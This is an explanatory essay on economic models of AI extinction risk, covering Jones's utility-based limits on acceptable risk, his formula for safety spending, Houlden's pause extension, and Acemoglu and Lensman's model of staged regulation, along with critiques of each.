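Economists describe how much good consumption does a person with a utility function, u(c), where c is consumption. In the standard version, an extra dollar is worth less the richer its owner is, and risk aversion (γ) sets how much less. At γ = 1, a person who becomes twice as rich gets half as much from one more dollar. At γ = 2 she gets a quarter as much, and at γ = 3 an eighth. The formulas are:

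- u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1 (called log utility)
- u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), when γ is above 1

Jones sets the utility of death at zero and includes a constant, ū, to make life better than death. The size of ū depends on how much people value staying alive.

Jones estimated the value of a year of life from the value of a statistical life, the sum implied by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. In US policy that sum is about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. In symbols, this ratio is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c), where u(c) is the utility of a year of life at consumption c and u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into consumption, and dividing by c converts that into years of consumption.

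If today's American average is c = 1, then v(1) = 6, so ū is 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. Utility at γ = 2 is therefore 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and stays below 7 however large c becomes. Log utility has no upper limit, though it grows slowly.

### When to switch the AI off

In the first model, a single decision-maker, called a social planner, chooses how long to run a powerful AI. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g and there is a yearly chance δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times today's level, and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones simplified the model by assuming that all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever.

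One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to each person's yearly utility. It also brings a chance δ of losing that utility altogether, at an expected cost of δ × u(c). The planner should continue while the gain is larger and stop when the two are equal. Rearranging gives the rule:

v(c) = g/δ

Population and the discount rate (how much less the planner values later years) drop out, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

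Jones set the growth rate g at 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and the yearly extinction risk δ at 1%. The planner then stops when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. Under log utility, this ratio is v(c) = 6 + log c, with today's consumption set to 1, so consumption has to rise to exp(10 − 6), or about 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

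At γ = 2, the same rule becomes 7c − 1 = 10, so consumption rises by only 57% over four and a half years, and the extinction risk is about 4%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The two planners judge the 40-year gamble differently because they gain different amounts of utility from higher consumption. With log utility, consuming 55 times as much raises utility from 6 to 10, and a 67% chance of 10 gives an expected utility of 6.7, more than the certain 6. At γ = 2, the same increase in consumption raises utility only from 6 to 6.98. The expected utility of the gamble is then about 4.7, so the planner would rather keep today's standard of living for ever.

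If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. That is less than the value of a year of life, which is already 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whichever γ is right. The decision changes at a yearly risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Nobody can measure the danger of a future AI precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 2%, and Jones wrote that the range of uncertainty surely includes both.

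Safer AI can also lead the log-utility planner to take more total risk. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years, with a 50% chance of extinction over that period. At γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 6%, whatever the yearly risk.

Jones has said the 33% surprised him. He told the audience in San Francisco that he had learned from the result that "I'm not log utility at all", because he would never take such a gamble, though he thought some other people might. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, his Stanford institute, quotes him as saying that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

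Poorer people should also accept more risk, because extra consumption benefits them more. Take someone with half the average American's consumption and γ = 2. A year of her life is worth 2.5 times what she consumes in that year. At a yearly risk of 2%, which the average American refuses outright, she would want the AI to run for over five years, at a total risk of 10%. But the formula fails at much lower incomes. Below a seventh of American consumption, about $5,700 a year, 7 − 1/c is negative, which would mean that the very poor are better off dead. Jones noted a milder form of the problem, that a year of life can hardly be worth less than the consumption it contains. He is probably right that people in poor countries should accept more risk, but the model can't be used to estimate how much more.

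### A one-time gamble

Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and he built a second model that doesn't use them. In this model, the planner either adopts the AI permanently or never adopts it. Adoption carries a one-time risk δ that everyone dies at once, and Jones solved for the highest δ at which adopting is still worthwhile. Unlike in the first model, consumption grows even without AI, at 2% a year. One person in a hundred dies each year, so life expectancy is 100 years.

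The calculation for γ = 2 discounts future years by 2% a year, with 1 percentage point for impatience (net of births) and 1 for mortality.

1. An endless stream of years at the ceiling of 7 is worth 7/0.02, or 350.
2. People fall short of the ceiling by 1/c, and the shortfall shrinks as they get richer. Its total value is 1/(0.02 + g).
3. Without AI, g is 2%, the shortfall is 25 and the future is worth 325.
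4. With AI and 10% growth, the shortfall is 8.3 and the future is worth 341.7.

The planner should adopt the AI if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, which requires the risk δ to be below 4.9%. If AI brought infinite consumption tomorrow (an economic singularity), the future would be worth its maximum of 350, and the risk limit would rise to 7.1%. Even unlimited wealth would add little because ordinary growth is already carrying people toward that maximum. With log utility or any γ below 1, utility has no upper limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones found this "unappealing" and saw it as a reason to prefer γ above 1.

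| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Jones chose a generous figure, 10%, for growth with AI. Cowen expects AI to add half a percentage point a year. With growth of 2.5% instead of 2%, the limit at γ = 2 falls to about 0.9%. By this reasoning, someone who shares Cowen's forecast and thinks there is even a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone should oppose building it. Cowen could answer that an AI too weak to speed up growth much is also too weak to kill everyone, and Jones's view that faster growth and extinction risk go together gives that answer some support.

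The limit on extinction risk differs greatly between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and estimates of γ do not rule out values in that range. The blogger harsimony (2024) puts the measured value at around 1.5 in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*. At that value, the limit for 10% growth is about 10%, twice the limit at γ = 2.

New inventions may also raise the ceiling. Jones explained the ceiling in San Francisco by saying that he doesn't need a fourth television or a third iPhone, but growth brings new products as well as more of the old ones. No amount of money could buy an antibiotic in 1800. Tom Houlden raises this point in a footnote to *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024) and credits the economist Philip Trammell. If new inventions keep raising the ceiling, fast growth is worth more than Jones's figures imply, and the limits at γ = 2 and 3 are too low.

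### Longer lives

An AI that could raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposed that it would cut mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. This lowers the combined discount rate from 2% to 1.5% and raises the value of the stream of years at the ceiling from 350 to 467. The acceptable risk at γ = 2 then rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Almost all of that comes from the longer lives. If AI halved mortality and did nothing for growth, the limit would still be about 26%. Extra consumption runs into the ceiling, but extra years of life do not, and they are in the same units as what is at risk. Jones said, "I don't care what kills me, I care about not dying." He said he had perhaps been a half-a-percent person before he thought about cures, and that his own preferences now pointed to 25%, meaning the risk he might accept rather than his P(doom).

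Expert surveys cited in a 2025 paper by Jones give mean estimates of the danger above 10%. For someone who believes a figure a little above 10% and has γ = 2, the decision depends entirely on whether AI brings the cures. The risk is at least twice what the planner would accept without them, but well below the limit if they are included. The cures would not change the decision for Alexander or Hanson, who took part in the 2023 debate. Alexander's 33% chance of extinction is above every limit in the table for γ = 2 or 3, and Hanson thought the chance so small that it would fall below all of them. Because they disagree about the size of the risk, sharing Jones's utility function would not bring them closer to agreement.

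### Giving the future more weight

In the 2023 paper, a planner who cares more about future generations accepts less extinction risk as long as AI brings only wealth, because extinction would eliminate those generations. When Jones cut the net rate for impatience and births from 1% to −0.45%, the extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2. As the combined discount rate approaches zero, that risk also approaches zero.

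With halved mortality, the result reverses and the limit rises to 91%. The combined rate is now 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so a constant stream of utility is worth 182 times its yearly value without AI and 2,000 times with it. The planner accepts such a high risk of extinction because the future with AI, if humanity survives, is worth about eleven times as much.

Much of the benefit comes from extra people. Jones held the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. He was aware of this and offered a second example, in which the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. In that example, the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%, down from 91%. Jones took this as showing that population growth was not important to the result, but although the direction of the result holds, the acceptable risk falls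 by nearly half.

The weight given to extra people makes a large difference at lower risks too. harsimony assumed that AI would raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year and compared several ways of valuing a larger population. The acceptable risk was 52% when each additional person counted in full and 8% when additional people counted for much less. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to value people who might never exist, and economics does not settle the question.

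### Later figures

The figures so far come from the 2023 working paper, and Jones now quotes lower ones. In San Francisco in September 2025, he put the highest acceptable extinction risk at 2% for γ = 2 and 0.5% for γ = 3. A month later, his slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), gave "2% or less" for both values of γ. With mortality halved, he put the limit at 25%, even for γ = 3.

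The change probably comes from a revision of the second model, which Houlden described in April 2024. In the revised version, each person discounts her own later years at one rate and the planner discounts future generations at another. If both rates are 1% and mortality is 1%, the limits for 10% growth are 2.2% for γ = 2 and 0.5% for γ = 3, which match what Jones said in San Francisco. They are lower than in 2023 because the planner gives more weight to people not yet born, who will be rich from ordinary growth anyway.

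The revision also makes the strange result about the future less extreme. According to the October slides, the 25% limit with halved mortality holds even if the planner does not discount future generations. Longer lives still justify accepting a large risk, but no longer one of 91%.

### What the model leaves out

For Jones's planner, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, because each person has a one-in-ten chance of dying either way. v(c) measures only what people would pay for their own lives, and leaves out what they would pay for their children to outlive them or for humanity to survive. Population in the second model also grows at a fixed rate from its starting level, so killing a tenth of people today makes every later generation a tenth smaller. Real populations recover from disasters, as Europe's did after the Black Death, but they cannot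 recover from extinction. Jones acknowledged that many people see the two risks differently and that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

He also noted that his model leaves out two possibilities that bear directly on policy: safety research might reduce the risk, and it might be best to wait until it has. His planner can only adopt the AI now or never, which makes a large gamble look better than it would if waiting were an option.

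Suppose the AI would halve mortality and bring 10% growth, γ is 2 and the risk is 25%. That is under the 29% limit, so the planner in the 2023 version adopts it at once. But if waiting ten years would bring the risk down to 23%, waiting is better, because at 25% the gamble is only slightly better than never having the AI and little is lost by putting it off. When the risk starts at 10%, the gamble is a much better one, and ten years of waiting would have to cut the risk to about 5% to be worthwhile. A risk below Jones's limit is therefore not enough to justify going ahead. One also has to know how fast the risk would fall with time and effort, and the model has no place for that. (Other economists have built models of delay in which people learn about the danger as they wait.)

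### Houlden's pauses

One of the two changes Houlden's extension makes to Jones's first model is that the economy grows at 2% a year when the AI is off, instead of standing still. With nearly log utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total chance of extinction from about 31% to 14%. If the returns to consumption diminish more sharply, the planner no longer switches the AI on. The 2% growth without AI matters much less when AI brings growth of 30%.

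The second change is a pause for safety work before the AI starts. Houlden assumed that a six-month pause would reduce the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30%. He found that the pause was worthwhile only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the reduction in risk was the larger one. The biggest gain was 3.27% of the value of the future. In all his other cases the pause did harm, because it delayed the benefits of growth.

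The more risk-averse planners gain least from caution because they run the AI for such a short time. With 30% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, the log-utility planner under Jones's original rule runs it for 80 years at a total risk of 55%, so the benefit of a small improvement in safety adds up over many years. The planner with γ = 2 stops after five years, at a total risk of under 5%.

Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At 10%, a five-year pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. He concluded that the planner would pause only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low.

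On 14 August 2025 Houlden added a correction. The program behind this last exercise had settled on local optima instead of the best available answers. With the corrected code, pausing was optimal in additional cases. He left the original table in place, so readers who skip the note at the top will overestimate the case against pausing.

A rough calculation supports the correction. With γ = 2, AI growth of 30%, a yearly risk of 1% and a discount rate of 2%, a year's pause that lowers the yearly risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by about half a percentage point. The delay reduces the value of the future by about a quarter of 1%, so the pause is worthwhile. By the same reasoning, a six-month pause with the same benefit would be worth even more, which also casts doubt on some of the losses in Houlden's earlier exercise, though his correction doesn't mention them.

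All of this assumes that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden warned that pausing is unlikely to do so unless people use the time for safety research. He also advised against taking his numbers literally.

Jones also moved toward safety work, after changing his mind about what AI could do. He gave OpenAI's o1 Pro a growth problem that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard, and it returned the right answer in five minutes. He told the San Francisco audience that this had made him realise AI was "changing a lot faster than I thought" and wonder whether society was spending far too little on reducing the risk. By 1 May 2026, his slides for Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, no longer included the Oppenheimer gamble, and the part on catastrophe was mostly about how much to spend on reducing the risk.

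## How much spending to reduce the risk does cost-benefit analysis justify?

Jones first took up the question of safety spending in early 2025. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much a society should spend to lower the chance that it kills everyone. He admitted that the question had at first struck him as "too open-ended" for standard economics, but he changed his mind because the response to Covid-19 was a recent case of a rich country giving up a lot of income to avoid deaths.

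He presented the paper at an NBER conference at Stanford in September 2025. The organisers had told authors to assume that transformative AI exists, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. The paper therefore accounts for doubts that such AI is coming only through the size of the risk.

### The Covid comparison

Covid killed about 1.3 million Americans, and Jones puts its mortality rate at around 0.3%. Staying at home and closing businesses cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP. Many AI experts put the risk from AI at 0.3% or more, so Jones suggested that a similar sacrifice to reduce it might be worthwhile.

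Jones didn't want to rely on the comparison with Covid, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% of GDP was the right amount to lose. In 2020 he and two co-authors had calculated that Americans should be willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a disease that would kill 0.44% of them. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, pointed out another difference in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Covid killed identifiable people, and the cost of avoiding it was fairly clear, while the harm from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Lashkari suggested a comparison with climate change instead, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

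Jones's better argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next two decades, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. This calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, without relying on longtermism, the view that the welfare of far-future people should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They think democratic governments can't use the longtermist argument because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

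But $100,000 is what a person should pay to make a 1% risk disappear. Safety research might remove only some of it, or none.

### The rule

Society should keep spending on safety until the last dollar of consumption it gives up is worth exactly as much as the safety that dollar buys. Jones rearranged this condition into a short formula:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, so the left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. The three terms on the right are:

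- η, the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%
- δ, the risk of extinction that remains
- V, the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption

Average consumption in the United States is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. For a cautious estimate, Jones assumed a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01. The ratio is then 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

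An effectiveness of 0.01 is a modest assumption if spending is already large. A tenfold increase in the safety budget would cut the risk by only about 2%, from 1% to 0.98%. But a tenfold increase from a million dollars would have the same effect, so the formula makes the first few dollars enormously productive. With η fixed at any positive number, the formula always justifies some spending.

Jones became more careful about this calculation within a few weeks. In a draft from January 2025, he wrote that it is "likely optimal" to spend at least 1.8% of GDP. By March he had changed this to "could be optimal" and added a passage to the introduction explaining that willingness to pay has to be multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending.

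### The full model

In the full model, effectiveness changes with the amount spent. The risk of extinction is 1%, and it arrives all at once after ten years. No amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the removable part, a second year's GDP removes half of what is then left, and so on. After k years' worth of GDP, the risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^k

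In a simpler version that Jones presented in slides from August 2025, spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%, risk aversion (γ) is 2, and the planner gives no weight to future generations.

The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in total. This reduces the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how these results change when one assumption changes.

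| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
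| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Some concern for future people | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The planner sometimes spends less when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the planner spends less than in the baseline because removing most of that risk takes less money. The last row also counts as many future people as are alive now, each with twice as much life ahead as today's average American. This triples what is at stake, which is still a small allowance by the standards of people who worry about the long-term future.

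The difference between 1.8% and 15.8% comes almost entirely from the effectiveness of spending, η. At the baseline optimum, η is 0.275, more than 27 times the cautious figure. Lashkari compared the two results in dollars per person, with about $1,000 under the cautious assumption, which he marked with two question marks, and about $14,000 under the full model.

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones solved the model 10 million times with random ones. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0 to 100%, and the share of that removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99%. The value of a life and the date of the danger also varied. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs, zero in 33%, and between those levels in fewer than 2%. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%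 of GDP, and the share of runs in which optimal spending was zero fell to about 13%.

### When the answer is zero

In the full model the first dollar buys only a limited amount of safety, and if that is worth less than a dollar the planner spends nothing. Jones's approximate condition for zero spending is

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, WTP is 0.6, because half of a 1% risk is removable and a life ten years from now is worth about 120 years of consumption today. The left side is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile.

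If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side falls to 0.3 and the best budget is zero. Making the spending five times less effective also gives zero. Under the exact equation, optimal spending rises above zero at a risk of about 0.24%, then climbs steeply. It reaches about a third of GDP at a 5% risk, which is the lower of the two medians that Jones quotes from a survey of AI researchers.

Under the model, disagreement about the size of the risk leads to opposite policies. Hanson gave no figure in 2023, but his phrase "crazy far" from prior experience suggests a probability well below 0.24%, which would justify no government spending. Alexander's 33% would justify something like a war economy.

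People who are merely unsure can't average the two policies in this way, because a government has to choose its budget before it learns which of the 10 million runs matches reality. Someone who sees a two-thirds chance that the risk is negligible and a one-third chance that it is 3% should plan for an average risk of about 1%. So the zeros in a third of Jones's runs are a weak argument for doing nothing, just as the fact that most years pass without a fire is a weak argument against insurance.

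### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The baseline result conflicts with the paper's own figures. Spending a year's GDP on safety costs $85,000 a person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person. Safety is not worth buying at that price, yet society in the baseline spends more than a year and a half's GDP on it.

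The explanation seems to be that the model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but compares the benefit with the cost of a single year. Counting all ten years of cost changes the answer as much as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% of GDP then applies to a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% to a risk of 5%. At a risk of 1%, the best budget is zero, and spending is worthwhile only above about 2.4%. The best budget would also be zero in far more than a third of the simulations. The paper's two discussants do not mention this in their published comments, and the formula is unchanged in Jones's August slides.

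If this is right, Jones's headline figures hold for people who accept the survey of AI researchers but not for people who think the risk is 1%. But if giving some weight to future people triples the stakes, as in the last row of the table, some spending is justified once the risk is above about 0.8%, and a 1% risk justifies spending about 2.7% of GDP a year.

The cautious estimate holds up better because it assumes that the first dollars do much more good than later ones. Whether that is true depends on AI research and can't be determined from the value of a statistical life. If 1.8% of a year's GDP is the total for the decade, the estimate comes to roughly $55 billion a year, well below the 1% of GDP in the paper's abstract but still a great deal of money.

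### How effective would the money be?

Jones offers no data on effectiveness. He calls 0.01 plausible, and the simulations use a range of 0 to 99%, which is so wide that it implies nobody knows the true value. Other economists also assume how effective the spending would be. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even for a risk of about 1%, a planner would permanently give up at least 10% of consumption, but they assume that this would remove the risk completely. The 10% is therefore a maximum price for complete safety, and a government would need to know how much spending would actually reduce the risk before it set a budget.

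Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, is far more hopeful than Jones. Over the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programmers to outperforming top experts, an AI company in the model moves computing power from its customers to safety research, mostly early on. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had in that period, and the chance of permanently losing control of AI falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with the lower estimate. This removes about a third or more of the risk at a tiny fraction of the cost in Jones's baseline, where spending a whole year of American GDP removes only a quarter. Gan describes these results as a scenario built on judgments about risk, so they don't show that Jones was too gloomy, only that two careful economists can differ widely on how much it costs to reduce the risk.

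It is also hard to say which spending counts as reducing the risk. Jones treats developing AI and working to make it safe as separate choices. Lashkari questioned whether they can be separated, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops. Gan allows for safety work that also makes AI more capable, and a regulator may struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research.

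One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk reduction each dollar was supposed to buy, and noted that many people in the field accuse others in it of having made the danger worse. He feared that $100 billion a year in government funding could leave the world worse off than no funding at all. That can't happen in Jones's formula for risk, where more spending can never increase the danger.

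Gans wrote *I think we will be ok* after the Stanford conference and well before he changed his mind in 2026. At the time, he thought the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence was to slow AI down dramatically, and that AI was too valuable for that to happen. If he was right about the method, most of the cost of safety would be lost economic growth, and research budgets would be a poor measure of it.

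### Actual spending

The software engineer Stephen McAleese used databases of grants to estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to *Future-proofing*, a 2025 New York Times article syndicated in DT Next. One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion, and this spending is about 0.03% of that.

Grants have grown quickly since then. The figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of donors compiled in mid-2026, add up to roughly $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from one donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice. The list leaves out government spending and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which could well be more than all the grants together.

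Even so, the grants expected for 2026 are less than 1% of what Jones's 1% of GDP would provide, and about a thirtieth of the $55 billion from the cautious estimate. In his August slides, Jones called $100 billion a year "straightforward" to justify. Lashkari put all AI investment in mid-2025 at about 1% of American GDP, so Jones was proposing to spend at least as much on safety as the country was then spending on AI itself.

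### Asteroids and other objections

In *Existential AI risk*, the published comment on Jones's paper, Judith Chevalier (2025) calls its main conclusion seemingly "incontrovertible" and then explains why governments may not act on it. Jones again values extinction as the sum of individual deaths. To see whether governments do the same, Chevalier looks at what the United States spends on deflecting asteroids.

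She put the yearly chance of a strike fatal to the United States, or to a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million, and guessed that about $3 billion of spending had halved it. Over ten years, that reduction saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at a cost of some $750,000 each. The benchmark in Jones's model, for a danger ten years away, is $7.5 million. Her calculation treats an asteroid big enough to destroy one city as if it would kill the whole population. Counting only larger asteroids raises the cost per life to about $1.2 million, still far too low to fit Jones's assumption.

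Chevalier treats this as evidence of what governments do, not as proof of what they should do. In a 2023 poll only 9% of Americans opposed asteroid defence, so the low spending probably doesn't mean people are indifferent to extinction. She thinks they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. That should be even harder for AI, where the probability is a matter of opinion.

Chevalier's other objection is that each country has a reason to let others pay for protection from extinction, because it covers everyone. During Covid, by contrast, people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. She also warned that if America restrained its own AI companies, poorer countries might take more risks to catch up.

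Because the benefit is shared worldwide, whether the spending is worthwhile also depends on whose lives a government counts. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP (about $30 trillion) lowers the chance of extinction by 0.25 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 20 million lives on average, at $1.5 million each. An American government that valued each life at $10 million would find this well worth the money if it counted everyone on Earth, but if it counted only Americans, it would be paying about $35 million per life. Another commenter on the Forum noted that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, which makes them some 300 times cheaper than the baseline, at least while there are still people they can help.

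*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also criticizes work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence will harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to help or harm them. Jones could allow for this by using a lower δ in the formula, but the formula doesn't determine how much lower it should be.

Jones came closest to replying in a January 2026 interview with Stanford's business school. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". He added that nobody needs to believe in a 90% chance of doom, since even 1% would justify large sums. The first claim is safer because it requires only a moderate risk and some useful work that nobody has yet funded, while the second runs into the problem of the ten years of cost.

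Jones also explained to Gilson why AI companies won't fix the problem themselves. Each company expects the others to race ahead whatever it does, and thinks it may be safer than they are, so it races too. He suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, and spending the revenue on safety research. Another option in his slides is to concentrate on narrow AI for purposes such as medical research. If narrow AI could find the cures that justified a large risk in his earlier model, there would be much less reason to take that risk.

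## What do other economic models say about delay, regulation and speed?

Jones's planner must adopt AI now or never, and learns nothing about the danger by waiting. Other economists have built models in which timing matters. Depending on the model, society should start slowly, speed up, or refuse to build the most powerful AI until it is almost perfectly safe. These recommendations differ mostly because the economists make different assumptions about the source of the danger.

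### The value of waiting

Waiting is valuable when a decision is hard to undo and time brings information. Suppose a country can adopt a new technology now, or in five years, when it will know whether the technology is harmful. There is an 80% chance of a gain worth 100 and a 20% chance of permanent damage worth 300, and waiting would reduce the gain to 90. Adopting now is worth 20 on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300), which passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting is worth 72 (0.8 × 90), because the country would then adopt the technology only if it proved harmless. If the country could instead withdraw the technology at the first sign of trouble and limit the damage to 15, adopting now would be worth 77 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 15), which is better than waiting.

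Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. The first version came out in July 2023, and Cowen shared the abstract that month in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2023).

In the model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses. The authors call this a disaster, and their examples include disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. If a disaster strikes, sectors that kept the old technology are unharmed. Some of the others can switch back, and the rest are stuck with the damage for good. The damage grows with the power of the technology. A planner adopts the new technology in a sector once

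extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance that the sector gets stuck × total loss if it does

As the years pass without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming, so the right side shrinks. The new technology's lead over the old one also widens, so the left side grows. Adoption therefore starts with the least dangerous sectors and then accelerates.

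In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of a disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms as well. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the new technology then cannot stop using it, and suffer damage of one to five times their output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

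| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using the new technology, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first two decades or so, the planner adopts the faster-growing technology more slowly, because permanent damage grows with the technology. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at $1 a year is worth $71 today if it grows at 2.6%, but $500 if it grows at 3.8%. The benefits grow too, but a delay gives up only those from the years of delay. This result requires large damage. When the damage in a sector is smaller than the output the sector gets from the new technology, faster growth speeds up adoption. The abstract of the first version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu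 and Lensman, 2023) omits this condition.

The 40 years also depend on the assumption that both technologies start out equally productive, which has little to do with danger. Switching therefore gains nothing at first, and at 2.6% growth no sector adopts the new technology for about 18 years. If the new technology were 20% better from the start, adoption would begin after about three years and finish after 35.

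### Taxes, bans and tests

Private firms adopt too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for the platforms. In their numerical example, a firm bears the square root of the damage it causes, so if a sector does damage worth four times its output, its firms bear only twice its output. Firms then finish adopting after about 30 years at the lower growth rate and 40 at the higher one, while the planner would take 43 and 59 years.

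A separate tax for each sector on using the new technology could correct this. For the sector just described, at 2.6% growth, the right tax starts at about 71% of output and falls to about 12% after 40 years without a disaster. A single tax for all sectors would slow adoption but could not change the order in which sectors adopt, which is a problem if the most dangerous sectors are also the ones where firms have least to lose. The paper therefore also considers a rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others free to choose. It presents this as support for the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI uses according to their risk.

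João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied a related problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which nobody knows in advance how much harm an algorithm will do to outsiders. They found that requiring official approval or testing is not enough to achieve the best result, but that mandatory testing combined with developer liability comes close when tests are cheap.

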